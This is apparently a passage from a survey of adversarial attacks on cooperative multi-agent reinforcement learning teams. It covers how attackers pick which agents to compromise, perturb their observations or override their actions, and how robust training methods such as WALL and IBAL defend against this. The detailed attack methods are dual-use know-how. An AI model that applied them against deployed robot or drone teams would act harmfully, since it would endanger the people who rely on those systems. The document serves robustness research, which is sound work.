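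An agent can be a good target because its mistakes do the team serious harm or because it is easy to fool. RTCA searches for harmful mistakes. Standen and colleagues, who attack the messages between agents, pick the agent that reacts most strongly to small changes in the messages it receives. Their full method, which also selects the messages to attack and when to attack them, did best in only half of 30 test scenarios, where it improved on the other attacks by 42% on average.

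### A policy that picks both the agent and its mistake

*Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation* presents AdapAM, which replaces the search with a trained policy. At each step, this policy takes the state of the game as input and selects one agent and one harmful action. The attacker then alters that agent's observation so that the agent takes the selected action.

Learning both choices at once would be hard because there are so many combinations. On 1c3s5z, nine units with up to 14 actions each make 126. AdapAM splits the decision between two networks:

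$$\pi(i, \tilde{u} \mid s) = C_1(i \mid s)\; C_2(\tilde{u} \mid s, i).$$

$C_1$ picks one of the nine units, and $C_2$ then picks one of the 14 actions, given the state and the chosen unit.

The policy learns with soft actor-critic, a reinforcement learning algorithm that gives a bonus for keeping choices varied. The attacker's reward is the negative of the team's, and the value of a choice moves towards the target

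$$y = -r + \gamma \big( Q(s', i', \tilde{u}') - \alpha \log \pi(i', \tilde{u}' \mid s') \big).$$

The $\alpha$ term is the bonus. The pair $(i', \tilde{u}')$ is the attacker's own next choice, so this estimate, unlike the output of RTCA's network, assumes that the attack will continue. The next target can be a different unit, so AdapAM can learn, for example, to pull one Marine out of the line and then exploit the gap by confusing its neighbour.

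AdapAM can produce the false observations without the agents' weights because it trains a substitute for each agent, called a proxy, by generative adversarial imitation learning. The proxy picks an action for each observation, and a second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish the proxy's observation-action pairs from the real agent's. The proxy is trained to produce pairs that the discriminator misclassifies as the real agent's, until its choices closely resemble that agent's. The attacker can then compute gradients through the proxy.

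The false observation $\tilde{o}$ comes from a method that Carlini and Wagner designed for image classifiers. It minimises

$$\lVert o - \tilde{o} \rVert + \max\Big( \max_{u \neq \tilde{u}} Z(u) - Z(\tilde{u}),\ 0 \Big),$$

where $o$ is the true observation and $Z(u)$ is the proxy's score for action $u$ when it receives $\tilde{o}$. If the proxy gives the wanted action a score of 1.2 and its favourite a score of 2.0, the second term is 0.8. It falls to zero once the wanted action catches up, and after that only the size of the change counts. The method therefore looks for the smallest change that works.

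A change just large enough to flip the proxy's decision may not flip the real agent's. Training partly accounts for this, because AdapAM feeds its false observations to the real team. If they repeatedly fail to change one agent's decisions, attacking that agent yields little reward, and the policy should learn to choose others.

AdapAM is black-box in that it never uses the team's weights or training algorithm. But the attacker still needs recordings of what every agent observed and did, many practice games against the team, the team's reward during practice, and the state of the game throughout. The AdapAM paper criticizes AMCA for relying on a team value, which a black-box attacker would not have. This objection is weak because AdapAM also learns a value from states and rewards. AdapAM's real advance over RTCA is that it constructs the false observation without the weights.

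### The comparison on StarCraft and football

AdapAM re-ran four earlier attacks against the same QMIX teams. Lin and colleagues' attack and AMI each targeted one fixed agent, the default. AMCA chose its own targets, and MASafe added random noise to the observations of all agents. The tests used StarCraft and two scenarios from Google Research Football, a simulator in which agents control players against a built-in team. One scenario is a counterattack, and in the other, 3_vs_1, three attacking players face one defender. The table gives win rates when the attacks intervene at every step.

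| Task | No attack | AdapAM | MASafe | AMCA | AMI | Lin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1c3s5z | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 17% | 25% |
| 8m | 100% | 0% | 6% | 17% | 25% | 32% |
| bane_vs_bane | 100% | 22% | 16% | 30% | 36% | 43% |
| 27m_vs_30m | 94% | 28% | 23% | 31% | 39% | 47% |
| Football, counterattack | 100% | 0% | 0% | 2% | 5% | 6% |
| Football, 3_vs_1 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 12% | 16% | 21% |

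The attacks on one fixed or selected agent rank in almost the same order in every test. AdapAM leaves the team with the fewest wins, and Lin and colleagues' attack leaves it with the most. AdapAM also beats AMI, although AMI sets its agent's actions directly. In these tests, AdapAM's ability to choose its target made up for its weaker control over that agent. On the football tasks, AdapAM reduced the average reward from 5.21 to 0.56 on one and from 5.43 to 0.99 on the other.

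On the two largest maps, MASafe, which adds noise to every agent's observations, did more damage than AdapAM, but only by five or six points. On 27m_vs_30m, MASafe corrupts the observations of all 27 Marines at each step, while AdapAM corrupts those of just one. AdapAM was also the hardest of the five attacks to detect on every task.

A determined attacker could do more damage with a fixed target than these results show. Hu and Zhang's attacks on one Marine on 8m and on the Colossus on 1c3s5z left almost no wins. Those attacks were on different teams and set the target's actions directly, but AMI also sets actions directly and left win rates of 25% and 17% here. AdapAM's 0% on these maps therefore doesn't prove that an attacker has to switch targets. The comparison lacks a fixed-target version of AdapAM that has tried each unit and kept the best one, so it can't separate the benefit of switching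 targets from the benefit of starting with a good target or using a better training method.

The researchers repeated the comparison with teams trained by ROMANCE, a method that exposes a team to a varied population of attackers during training. These are the win rates of the ROMANCE teams:

| Task | No attack | AdapAM | MASafe | AMCA | AMI | Lin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1c3s5z | 91% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 19% | 29% |
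| 8m | 94% | 0% | 10% | 14% | 22% | 37% |
| bane_vs_bane | 90% | 24% | 21% | 31% | 33% | 38% |
| 27m_vs_30m | 84% | 29% | 25% | 33% | 37% | 45% |
| Football, counterattack | 91% | 0% | 3% | 3% | 6% | 13% |
| Football, 3_vs_1 | 98% | 0% | 10% | 12% | 16% | 23% |

Without an attack, teams trained with ROMANCE had win rates 2 to 10 percentage points lower than those of ordinary teams. Under AdapAM, which changes its target, their win rates were at most 2 points higher. The training also helped little against AMI, which attacks one fixed agent and might be expected to be easier to defend against. Under AMI, win rates ranged from 3 points lower to 2 points higher than those of ordinary teams.

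### One fixed member or one member at a time

AdapAM touches one agent per step, just as AMI does, but over a whole game it can touch every agent. An attacker like this has a roaming target, while an attacker that owns one particular member has a fixed one. Let $J(i_1, \dots, i_T)$ be the lowest total reward to which an attacker can reduce the team if it attacks agent $i_t$ at step $t$. Then

$$\min_{i_1, \dots, i_T} J(i_1, \dots, i_T) \;\leq\; \min_i J(i, i, \dots, i),$$

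because an attacker that is free to move can always choose to stay where it is. With the same control over whichever agent it attacks, a roaming attacker is at least as powerful as a fixed one.

Switching targets can do much more damage than attacking the same agent throughout if mistakes have lasting effects. Suppose that one forced step backwards takes a Marine out of the fight for five steps, because it has to walk back and find a target again. An attacker with a fixed target can keep only that Marine out, but one that switches to a new Marine at each step soon has five out at once. In a team of eight, that leaves only three fighting, even though the attacker interferes with only one agent at a time.

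This may explain why AdapAM does so much damage to large teams. With a fixed target, Hu and Zhang's attacker left a team of 25 Marines winning roughly 70% of its games, while AdapAM reduced the win rate of 27 Marines to 28%. However, the second team faces 30 enemies and has a smaller margin for losses, and the fixed-target attacks in the AdapAM comparison also reduced its win rate, to 39% and 47%. Those two figures are the relevant ones for a team with one hijacked Marine, because the 28% applies only when the attacker can reach every Marine.

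The two kinds of attacker need different access. Someone who hijacks a drone or joins traffic with a self-driving car has a fixed target. AdapAM's paper suggests that an attacker could alter observations by sticking a printed patch on an agent's camera, but the patch couldn't switch to another agent. To change targets several times per second, the attacker would need access to every agent's sensors or to a network that carries all their observations. An attacker with that access would usually have no technical reason to target only one agent per step, although targeting more would make the attack easier to notice.

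### Choosing many agents in a large team

One compromised agent may not be enough to defeat a team of 100. *Vulnerable Agent Identification in Large-Scale Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) studies a fixed-target attack in which the attacker picks $K$ of $N$ agents at the start of a game and controls them until the end. Some of the same researchers developed AMI.

The number of possible sets grows very quickly. There are about 4.4 billion ways to choose 8 agents from 64. To compare them properly, the attacker would have to train a separate attack on each set. This would take about 700,000 years on one machine if each run took 1.4 hours, as one did in the experiments.

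Ranking the agents one by one doesn't solve the problem, because their contributions overlap. Suppose that a team has six tasks and that a task fails if any agent assigned to it is compromised:

| Compromised agents | Tasks that fail | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 4 |
| Agent 2 | 1, 2, 5 | 3 |
| Agent 3 | 3, 4, 6 | 3 |
| Agents 1 and 2 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 5 |
| Agents 2 and 3 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 6 |

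Agent 1 is the best single target but isn't part of the best pair. This is an instance of the maximum coverage problem, which is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. Li, Mao and colleagues construct a team game for each coverage problem, which proves that choosing the agents to attack is at least as hard. The proof concerns the worst case, so the choice in a particular game may be much easier.

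They make the problem manageable with a mean-field model. Instead of tracking every other agent, each agent responds to its own state and to the share of agents in each state, $\mu$. The model therefore gets no bigger as the team grows. A compromised agent follows the attacker's policy $\pi_{att}$ to the extent $\epsilon^i$ and its trained policy $\pi^i$ otherwise:

$$\hat{\pi}^i = \epsilon^i \pi_{att} + (1 - \epsilon^i)\, \pi^i.$$

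When $\epsilon^i = 1$, the attacker controls agent $i$ completely. The average of all the $\epsilon^i$, written $\xi$, measures how much of the team the attacker controls.

The next step separates the choice of agents from the training of the attack. The value of a state under the worst possible attack normally involves a minimum over all attack policies. Using a result from convex analysis, the Fenchel–Rockafellar transform, Li, Mao and colleagues replace that minimum with a penalty on the ordinary value update $\mathcal{B}$:

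$$\mathcal{B}^R V^i = \mathcal{B} V^i - (\epsilon^i + \xi + \epsilon^i \xi)\, \lVert Q^i \rVert_q.$$

$\lVert Q^i \rVert_q$ measures the overall size of the agent's Q-values. If the attacker fully controls 8 of 64 agents, $\xi$ is 0.125, so the factor in front is $1 + 0.125 + 0.125 = 1.25$ for a compromised agent and 0.125 for a teammate, which is affected only through the others. The attacker can learn all these values from about 100 recorded games of normal play, without training any attack. It then adds agents to the set one at a time, looking for a large drop in the team's average value. One version picks the agent that gives the largest immediate drop, and another learns the sequence of choices by reinforcement learning. The attacker trains a harmful policy only once, after the set is complete.

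The paper states that this separation preserves the best choice of agents. One reason to doubt this is that the penalty treats the attacker's change to a policy as any list of numbers whose overall magnitude is within a limit, while changes in probabilities must sum to zero. For example, if all of an agent's actions are worth 10, forcing it to switch between them does no harm, yet the formula still subtracts a penalty.

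The other problem is that each $V^i$ depends on how many other agents the attacker controls but not on which ones. Once $K$ agents are under full control, the sum of the values is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} V^i(0, \tfrac{K}{N}) \;-\; \sum_{i \in \mathcal{K}} \Big( V^i(0, \tfrac{K}{N}) - V^i(1, \tfrac{K}{N}) \Big),$$

where $\mathcal{K}$ is the chosen set and the arguments are $\epsilon^i$ and $\xi$. To minimise this, the attacker only has to compute the term in brackets for each agent and take the $K$ largest. That is a simple ranking, so the estimate leaves out exactly the overlaps that made the problem hard.

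The estimates still work fairly well for choosing targets. Across different sets of agents, their correlation with the results of attacks that the researchers actually trained was 0.97 in a simulated battle and 0.91 in a taxi task. Estimates that exaggerate the damage from every set are good enough as long as they rank the sets correctly.

In the battle, two armies of equal size fight on a grid. The table shows the attacked army's average reward when the attacker fully controls the chosen agents, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack.

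| Army size | Compromised agents | Random choice | RTCA's search | One-by-one choice | Learned choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 8 | 298 | 301 | 288 | 282 |
| 64 | 16 | 97 | 86 | 72 | 78 |
| 64 | 32 | −153 | −193 | −214 | −930 |
| 144 | 18 | 731 | 650 | 611 | 505 |
| 144 | 36 | 250 | 155 | 86 | 86 |
| 144 | 72 | −1,809 | −2,221 | −2,580 | −2,838 |

The comparison doesn't include an unattacked army, so it shows how much the choice of agents adds to the loss but not the total loss. For the smaller army, the number of compromised agents mattered far more than which ones were chosen. Choosing the 8 agents well instead of randomly lowered the reward by 17 points, which is well within the variation between runs, while compromising 8 more random agents lowered it by 201. Selection mattered more in the larger army, where choosing 18 agents well lowered the reward by 225 points and compromising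 18 more random agents lowered it by 480. The −930 result deserves some caution because it is so far from the others in its row.

At least one of the two new methods beat all the alternatives in 17 of 18 settings, which also include taxis and a flock of up to 400 simulated birds that follow fixed rules. The exception was the setting with 16 of 100 taxis compromised, where RTCA's search did slightly better. The taxi results are harder to interpret because the reported reward rises as the attacker compromises more taxis, so they are useful only for comparing methods at the same number of compromised taxis. With 36 of 100 taxis compromised, the reward was 652 under the learned choice and 884 under a random choice.

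The attack was much weaker when the attacker had only partial control. With 72 of 144 soldiers compromised, attacking the learned choice of soldiers left a reward of −152 at $\epsilon = 0.3$ and −406 at $\epsilon = 0.7$, compared with −2,838 at full control. Soldiers that still follow their training even 30% of the time evidently preserve much of the army's performance. Hu and Zhang's attacker needed far less control per agent, but it could choose when to interfere, whereas a fixed $\epsilon$ spreads the interference over the whole game.

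The learned values also show where the vulnerable agents are. In the battle, they stand on the side facing the enemy, where they do most of the fighting. Choosing the agents that can see the most others works little better than choosing at random, because it favours soldiers in the middle of the crowd. In the taxi task, the most valuable taxis are near the centre, where most customers are. A compromised agent also lowers the value of its teammates. In the battle, it mainly affects soldiers in the same row, because it can draw them in the wrong direction. A compromised taxi mostly harms the taxis to its left, because it blocks their way to the centre.

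## Attacking one unit and then the units that help it

A team can sometimes repair the damage when one of its units misbehaves. For example, a healthy Marine steps in front of a wounded one, or a Medivac flies over to heal it. The Wolfpack attack, which Lee and colleagues presented in July 2025 and modelled on how wolves hunt, targets the units that help. The attacker replaces one action of a randomly chosen unit, then for the next three steps replaces the actions of the units most likely to respond.

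The attacker therefore compromises several agents. On 8m it overrides four of the eight Marines in one attack, though never more than three at the same step. The results are still relevant to teams with a single compromised member, because they indicate how much such a team depends on how the other members respond.

Each forced action is the one that gives the lowest team value if everyone else acts normally:

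$$\tilde{u}^i = \arg\min_{u^i} Q_{tot}(s, u^i, \mathbf{u}^{-i}).$$

In VDN and QMIX, Wolfpack simply makes an attacked unit take the action with the lowest value under that unit's own Q-function. Hu and Zhang had already shown that a learned choice of action can do much more damage. Wolfpack's contribution is its method for choosing which units to attack and when.

Lee and colleagues trained their attackers separately from the teams attacked in the tests, so the attack doesn't seem to need the target team's weights. But it needs the true state of the game and the ability to override any unit.

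### Predicting which units will help

The attacker doesn't wait to see who comes to help. It predicts the helpers from the Q-values at the moment of the first forced action, starting with the loss in team value that this action causes:

$$\Delta Q_{tot} = Q_{tot}(s, \mathbf{u}) - Q_{tot}(s, \tilde{\mathbf{u}}).$$

It then computes how each teammate's Q-values would change if the team took one learning step to reduce that loss:

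$$\tilde{Q}^j = Q^j - \alpha\, \frac{\partial \Delta Q_{tot}}{\partial Q^j}.$$

Finally, it turns the old and new Q-values into probabilities with the softmax function and measures the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them. The $m$ teammates with the largest divergence are the helpers. On every map in the experiments, $m$ is half the number of teammates, rounded down.

The learning step changes only the Q-value of the teammate's current action. If that action has probability $p$ and its Q-value changes by a small amount $\delta$, the divergence is roughly $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^2\, p(1-p)$. A change of +0.5 raises the action's probability from 50% to 62% for an undecided unit, but only from 95% to 97% for a unit that was already nearly certain. The divergence is about six times larger for the undecided unit. The method therefore favours units whose Q-values strongly affect the size of the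 loss and whose next action is uncertain.

That measures helpfulness only indirectly, but it picked sensible targets in one game that Lee and colleagues describe. On the map MMM, where each side has a Medivac, two Marauders and seven Marines, the attacker forced unit 8 to walk forward into enemy fire. For comparison, Lee and colleagues first chose as helpers the four units whose observations were most similar to unit 8's. This missed the Medivac, which healed unit 8, and another unit that shielded it, and unit 8 survived. The Q-value method picked both of these and two units that were shooting at unit 8's attackers, and unit 8 died.

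### Predicting when the attack will cost most

To choose the moment, the attacker adds up the expected losses over the whole attack, which lasts four steps:

$$\Delta Q^{WP}_t = \sum_{l=t}^{t+3} \Delta Q_{tot,\,l}.$$

The later terms depend on states that the game hasn't reached yet. Lee and colleagues train a transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models, to predict the next state and observations from recorded games. During training, the attacker uses these predictions to simulate the attack and compute the losses. A second transformer learns to estimate the total directly, so the attacker doesn't have to simulate every possible attack during a test game.

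At each step, the attacker compares the predicted loss from attacking now with the losses from attacking at each of the next 19 steps. It attacks now with probability

$$P_t = \frac{\exp(\Delta Q^{WP}_t / T)}{\sum_{l=t}^{t+19} \exp(\Delta Q^{WP}_l / T)}.$$

The temperature $T$ controls how strongly the choice of when to attack favors the best moment. Suppose attacking now would lower the team's score by 1 point and attacking at any later step would lower it by 0.5. At $T = 10$, the probability of attacking now is 5.2%, barely above the 5% of a purely random choice. It rises to 12.5% at $T = 0.5$, the value used in the experiments, and to 89% at $T = 0.1$. Lee and colleagues chose 0.5 because training against the attack at that value produced the most robust teams, so the most damaging value might be different.

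The predicted losses share the weakness of other attacks based on $Q_{tot}$, because each term ignores any later interference.

### How much damage comes from hitting the helpers

Lee and colleagues compared Wolfpack with random interference and with single-target attackers from ROMANCE's evolved population. They allowed each method the same number of attacked steps, but counted each step once no matter how many units the attacker overrode in it. On 8m, this lets one Wolfpack attack replace up to $1 + 3 \times 3 = 10$ actions, compared with four for a single-target attacker.

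The table gives win rates for ordinary QMIX teams, averaged over five training runs. The last two columns give the maximum number of replaced actions per game.

| Map | No attack | Random | Single-target | Wolfpack | Actions, single-target | Actions, Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3m | 99.2% | 69.6% | 66.5% | 31.0% | 4 | 4 |
| 3s_vs_3z | 99.2% | 91.4% | 72.4% | 84.4% | 8 | 8 |
| 2s3z | 98.0% | 80.4% | 54.0% | 39.8% | 8 | 14 |
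| 8m | 97.6% | 69.0% | 71.2% | 11.4% | 4 | 10 |
| 1c3s5z | 99.1% | 94.8% | 83.0% | 59.2% | 8 | 26 |
| MMM | 99.2% | 66.4% | 70.6% | 10.4% | 8 | 26 |
| Mean | 98.7% | 78.6% | 69.6% | 39.4% | | |

The paper's list of settings swaps the numbers of attacked steps for 3m and 3s_vs_3z. This doesn't affect the comparison between the attacks, because with one helper they replace the same number of actions as each other, with or without the swap.

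The two largest collapses were on 8m and MMM, where Wolfpack replaced 2.5 and 3.25 times as many actions as the single-target attackers. The overall means therefore exaggerate the benefit of attacking the helpers. The fairest comparisons are on 3m, where Wolfpack was far stronger, and 3s_vs_3z (three Stalkers against three Zealots), where it was weaker.

Lee and colleagues repeated the experiment with VDN and with QPLEX, a relative of QMIX that can represent more kinds of team value. VDN's mean win rate was 44.1% under Wolfpack and 73.8% under single-target attacks, while QPLEX's was 33.1% and 57.2%. On the two maps with equal numbers of actions, Wolfpack did more damage to both algorithms, but the gap was large only for VDN on 3m (20.5% against 54.5%).

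VDN weights every teammate equally, so its weights can't be used to predict which units will help. Wolfpack still lowered VDN's mean win rate by 51.5 percentage points, not much less than the 59.3 points for QMIX. Some of the damage therefore probably comes from disrupting several units at once, whichever units they are.

The choice of helpers and timing does matter, though. On 8m and MMM, Lee and colleagues changed parts of the attack while keeping its size the same. The attack was weaker when it targeted the nearest units instead of the predicted helpers, or when it started at random moments. It was much weaker when it chose both the helpers and the moments at random. The choice of the first unit seems less important. Picking the one whose worst action would lower the team value most made the attack only slightly stronger on MMM.

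One game on 8m shows how a short attack can decide a battle. Normally, wounded Marines in this team fall back while healthy ones move to the front. The attacker overrode one Marine at step 5 and three healthy teammates at steps 6 to 8, so nobody replaced the first Marine at the front. The enemy concentrated its fire on that Marine between steps 10 and 19 and killed it, although the attacker had already stopped interfering. The rest of the team then lost the battle.

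### Teams that learn to cover for a disrupted member

Lee and colleagues tested whether six kinds of robust training can prepare a team for this. Each started from the same kind of ordinary QMIX team. Their own method, WALL, trains the team against Wolfpack. RARL trains it against one learned attacker, RAP against a group of them, and ROMANCE against its evolved single-target attackers. ERNIE penalises policies that react strongly to small changes in their observations. The table gives mean win rates over the six maps.

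| Training | No attack | Random | Single-target | Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary QMIX | 98.7% | 78.6% | 69.6% | 39.4% |
| Random attacks | 99.3% | 89.4% | 76.9% | 63.5% |
| RARL | 92.5% | 78.0% | 77.9% | 52.5% |
| RAP | 94.7% | 86.0% | 81.5% | 58.5% |
| ERNIE | 99.1% | 82.7% | 76.0% | 50.5% |
| ROMANCE | 97.0% | 87.8% | 87.5% | 59.1% |
| WALL | 99.4% | 95.9% | 93.6% | 93.4% |

ROMANCE teams coped well with attacks on single units but won only 59.1% of their games against Wolfpack, which also attacks the units that help the first target. They did no better against Wolfpack than teams trained with random interference.

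The larger number of replaced actions can't fully explain this failure, because both attacks replace at most four actions on 3m. There, the ROMANCE team won 85.8% of its games under single-target attacks but only 34.8% under Wolfpack. With VDN the rates were 93.8% and 46.5%, and with QPLEX they were 80.3% and 38.5%. A team that has learned to survive one unit's mistakes can evidently still depend on how the next unit responds. On 3s_vs_3z, however, the ROMANCE team still won 98.6% of its games under Wolfpack.

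WALL teams won 93.4% of their games under Wolfpack and also did best, on average, against the other attacks. Their results in ordinary games were no worse. In one game on 8m, the Marines that the attacker left alone spread out to disperse the enemy's fire, and healthy ones moved forward to protect the first target. On MMM, units stepped in front of the target and shot at the enemies attacking it. More of the team's units survived than in an ordinary team's game without any attack.

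These teams had the same units as the ones that collapsed, so the difference lies in what they had learned. In training on 8m, the attacker struck twice per game and replaced up to 20 actions, twice as many as in the tests. The team learned less when the attacker targeted four helpers instead of three on 8m, or struck too many times per game, because the team rarely had a chance to discover a successful response. When the attacker targeted only one helper in training, the team wasn't prepared for the full attack.

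The paper cites a proof that training of this kind converges, but the proof assumes a fixed attacker. WALL's attacker uses the team's current Q-values to choose its actions, and these values change throughout training. The evidence for WALL is therefore experimental, and it comes from tests on one benchmark by the people who designed both the attack and the defence. They also tested WALL against new training runs of Wolfpack, which rules out the possibility that it only memorised one particular attacker, but it may still be specialised to this type of attack.

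### A different attack from the same laboratory

Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested WALL under less familiar conditions. This isn't an independent check, because the first author and laboratory are the same, but they now had a reason to look for WALL's weaknesses. When they reran the Wolfpack attack on the same six maps, they confirmed the main result, with average win rates of about 40% for ordinary QMIX teams, 64% for ROMANCE and 92% for WALL.

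Their new attack divides the team into two groups and hides each from the other by setting the relevant parts of the observations to zero. It also replaces the smaller group's actions with ones that reveal as little as possible about what the other group is doing, which often makes the units retreat. Attacks that minimise Q-values tend to make units move back and forth instead, which the researchers attribute to QMIX's unreliable estimates for actions it rarely ranks highest.

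They also tested teams with one randomly chosen unit disabled and no attacker. IBAL is their method of training against the new attack. All figures are win rates.

| Map | New attack: QMIX | New attack: WALL | New attack: IBAL | Disabled unit: QMIX | Disabled unit: WALL | Disabled unit: IBAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3m | 0.0% | 0.0% | 78.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 25.0% |
| 3s_vs_3z | 6.2% | 26.2% | 91.7% | 5.2% | 37.5% | 93.5% |
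| 2s3z | 3.1% | 13.5% | 78.7% | 0.0% | 7.3% | 81.7% |
| 8m | 7.3% | 13.5% | 88.4% | 13.3% | 25.4% | 87.0% |
| 1c3s5z | 18.8% | 18.8% | 91.3% | 80.8% | 80.2% | 99.0% |
| MMM | 0.0% | 13.5% | 88.7% | 51.0% | 77.1% | 92.7% |

WALL gives little protection against the new attack, which interferes much more than Wolfpack does. On the three smallest maps, the new attack replaces one unit's action at every step, whereas Wolfpack stops after a few steps. WALL teams have practised getting through short disruptions, after which every surviving unit is useful again, but not fighting a whole battle without one unit. They do poorly on most maps when a unit is disabled.

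On 2s3z, the map where one compromised Stalker was enough to defeat the team, ordinary QMIX teams lost every game with a random unit disabled, while IBAL teams won 81.7%. The four remaining units are therefore strong enough to beat five, and ordinary teams mostly lack the right tactics. This result is much more encouraging than that of Zhao and colleagues, whose training with crashed units helped only modestly on the larger map 3s5z. However, the IBAL researchers chose the method's settings partly by its performance with a disabled unit.

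Better tactics can only help so much, and no method could win with two disabled units on 3m, 3s_vs_3z, 2s3z or 8m. On 8m, ordinary teams won 54.3% of games when every unit started with 10% less health and 52.5% with 15% less, but none with 20% less. The sudden drop makes sense given how many shots a Marine can survive. A Marine has 45 points of health and loses 6 per shot from another Marine, so it normally dies on the eighth shot. With 10% or 15% less health it dies on the seventh, and with 20% less on the sixth. Even IBAL teams won only 20.0% of games with 20% less health, although by Lanchester's square law eight such Marines are about as strong as seven healthy ones. IBAL evidently prepares a team for a missing member much better than for weaker members.

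A separate group, Li et al. (2025), found the same lack of transfer between kinds of disturbance. In *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, they report that teams that tolerate noise in every agent's actions may still fail when a single agent's observations are noisy. *Bayesian Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Against Unknown Adversaries* proposes a way to prepare teams for attackers whose goals are not known in advance. It groups possible attackers by how well a reference team performs against them, so that training can cover a range of attacks with a limited number of types.

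## Attacks in particle and continuous-control tasks

Most of the collapses so far happened in StarCraft battles, which have two features that could exaggerate them. A battle ends in a win or a loss, so a team that still deals about half its usual damage may lose every game, as the team on 2s3z did. StarCraft actions are also discrete, so a Stalker either shoots or walks away. In many other cooperative tasks, an action is a number, such as how hard to push, and the result is a score with no threshold for winning.

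### Particle and robot tasks

The particle task "spread", also called cooperative navigation, has three agents and three landmarks. In "reference", two agents each have to reach one of three landmarks. Each agent knows its partner's destination but not its own, so they must exchange messages as they move. One compromised agent is half of this team, and it can fail by going to the wrong place or by misdirecting its partner.

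In multi-agent MuJoCo, the agents control different joints of the same robot. Ant 4x2 is a four-legged robot with one agent per leg, each moving two joints. HalfCheetah 6x1 has six agents with one joint each, while HalfCheetah 2x3 and Walker2d 2x3 have two agents with three joints each. The team earns reward for moving forward. If one of Ant's agents is compromised, the other three legs still have to carry that agent's leg, whereas a StarCraft team can sometimes keep fighting without a compromised unit.

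Continuous actions also change how an observation attack works. A QMIX agent switches between discrete actions, while a policy that outputs a force adjusts that force slightly in response to almost any change in the observation. An attacker can therefore compute how each number in the observation affects the action and, through it, the robot's movement.

### Steering a robot towards a failure state

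Pham and colleagues built their attack, c-MBA, on this property. It extends an approach from *Toward Evaluating Robustness of Deep Reinforcement Learning with Continuous Control*, which attacked single agents using a learned model of their environment. c-MBA's target teams were trained with MADDPG, an algorithm by Lowe and colleagues. MADDPG gives each agent a policy with continuous actions and, during training, a second network that evaluates those actions using all agents' observations.

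The attacker first records a million steps of play, some with the team's trained policies and some with random actions. It then trains a neural network $f$ on these recordings to predict the next state from the current state and the joint action. Because some of the play is random, the network also learns what happens when the team does not behave well.

Next, the attacker picks a failure state $s_{fail}$, in which the team is doing badly. For Walker2d, Pham and colleagues set the body's height to zero, because the game ends when the robot falls. For HalfCheetah and Ant, they set the forward or horizontal speed to zero. These choices require knowing what each number in the state means. The attacker can instead use the state that followed the lowest-reward step in the recorded data, which requires no such knowledge and no extra data. This state worked at least as well as the hand-picked one.

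At each step of a game, the attacker then looks for a small change $\Delta s$ to the compromised agent's observation that solves

$$\min_{\Delta s}\ d\big(f(s_t, \mathbf{u}_t),\, s_{fail}\big), \qquad u^i_t = \pi^i(s^i_t + \Delta s), \qquad \lVert \Delta s \rVert \leq \epsilon,$$

where $d$ is a distance and the teammates act on their true observations. The model $f$ receives the true state, because the false observation changes only what the agent does.

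As a made-up example, suppose the model predicts a next speed of $v' = v + 0.1\,(u^1 + u^2)$, and agent 1 pushes with force $u^1 = 1 - 4x$, where $x$ is one number in its observation. Each unit increase in $x$ changes the next speed by $0.1 \times (-4) = -0.4$, so the attacker can lower the next speed by 0.02 by raising $x$ by the full budget of 0.05. This change is small, but the attacker repeats it at every step. In the real attack, both the policy and the model are neural networks, so the attacker follows the gradient in several small moves and brings the change to the observation back within the budget after each one.

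c-MBA plans only one step ahead. The failure state partly makes up for this, since each step pulls the robot in the same bad direction. It would probably work less well where the way to failure leads through states that look harmless, as in the game with which Hu and Zhang showed that the best moment to attack can look unimportant.

The attack can work with a crude model of the dynamics. On Ant, Pham and colleagues compared a model trained on all the data for 100 passes with one trained on a fifth of the data for a single pass. The second model's prediction error was more than twice as large (0.79 against 0.33), but attacks using the two models did similar damage.

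The c-MBA paper claims an advantage over Lin and colleagues' adversarial policy, which it says can only be trained with control of all the agents. But c-MBA's own recordings include a team acting at random, and that too requires control of all the agents. c-MBA is also a white-box attack, because it computes gradients through the compromised agent's policy.

### What c-MBA cost the robots

Pham and colleagues compared c-MBA with two kinds of random noise and with an adapted version of Lin and colleagues' attack. The adapted version trains the adversarial policy for a million steps and searches for a false observation using repeated small gradient steps instead of d-JSMA.

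With one leg of Ant compromised and an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.05, c-MBA reduced the team's reward by 66% more than the adapted attack, 503% more than Gaussian noise and 806% more than uniform noise. If uniform noise lowered the reward by 1 point, Gaussian noise would lower it by about 1.5, the adapted attack by about 5.5 and c-MBA by about 9. With two legs compromised and half the budget, the gaps were similar, at 68%, 522% and 713%.

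These percentages compare one loss with another, so they don't measure how much reward the robot had left, and nine times a negligible loss may still be small. Pham and colleagues also write that c-MBA can reduce the team reward "up to 8-9×". This seems to be the same comparison with noise and doesn't mean the robot earned a ninth of its normal reward.

In one illustration, c-MBA altered the observations of a single leg, and Ant flipped over, ending the game after 440 steps. The other attacks failed to topple it. A standard MuJoCo game lasts up to 1,000 steps, so the robot lost more than half of its time to earn reward. This is the closest equivalent to a lost battle in these tasks, and it shows that a physical team can fail outright because of one member with continuous actions.

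The adapted attack may have been a weak baseline. It learns which actions would be harmful if the attacker could set them freely, but a budget of 0.05 may be too small to induce many of those actions. c-MBA considers only what the altered observation can achieve. On HalfCheetah 6x1, with a limit of 1.0 on the sum of all changes, c-MBA's advantage was up to 156% over the adapted attack but only about 40% over either kind of noise. The adapted attack apparently did less damage there than random noise, despite being more sophisticated.

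Pham and colleagues also let the attacker choose its targets at every step. A small network divides the perturbation among the agents in shares that add up to one, and the attacker optimises these shares together with the false observations. It then keeps only the changes to the agents with the largest shares. Repeating the optimisation for those agents sometimes made the attack stronger, probably because the earlier round had tuned each change at a fraction of its final size.

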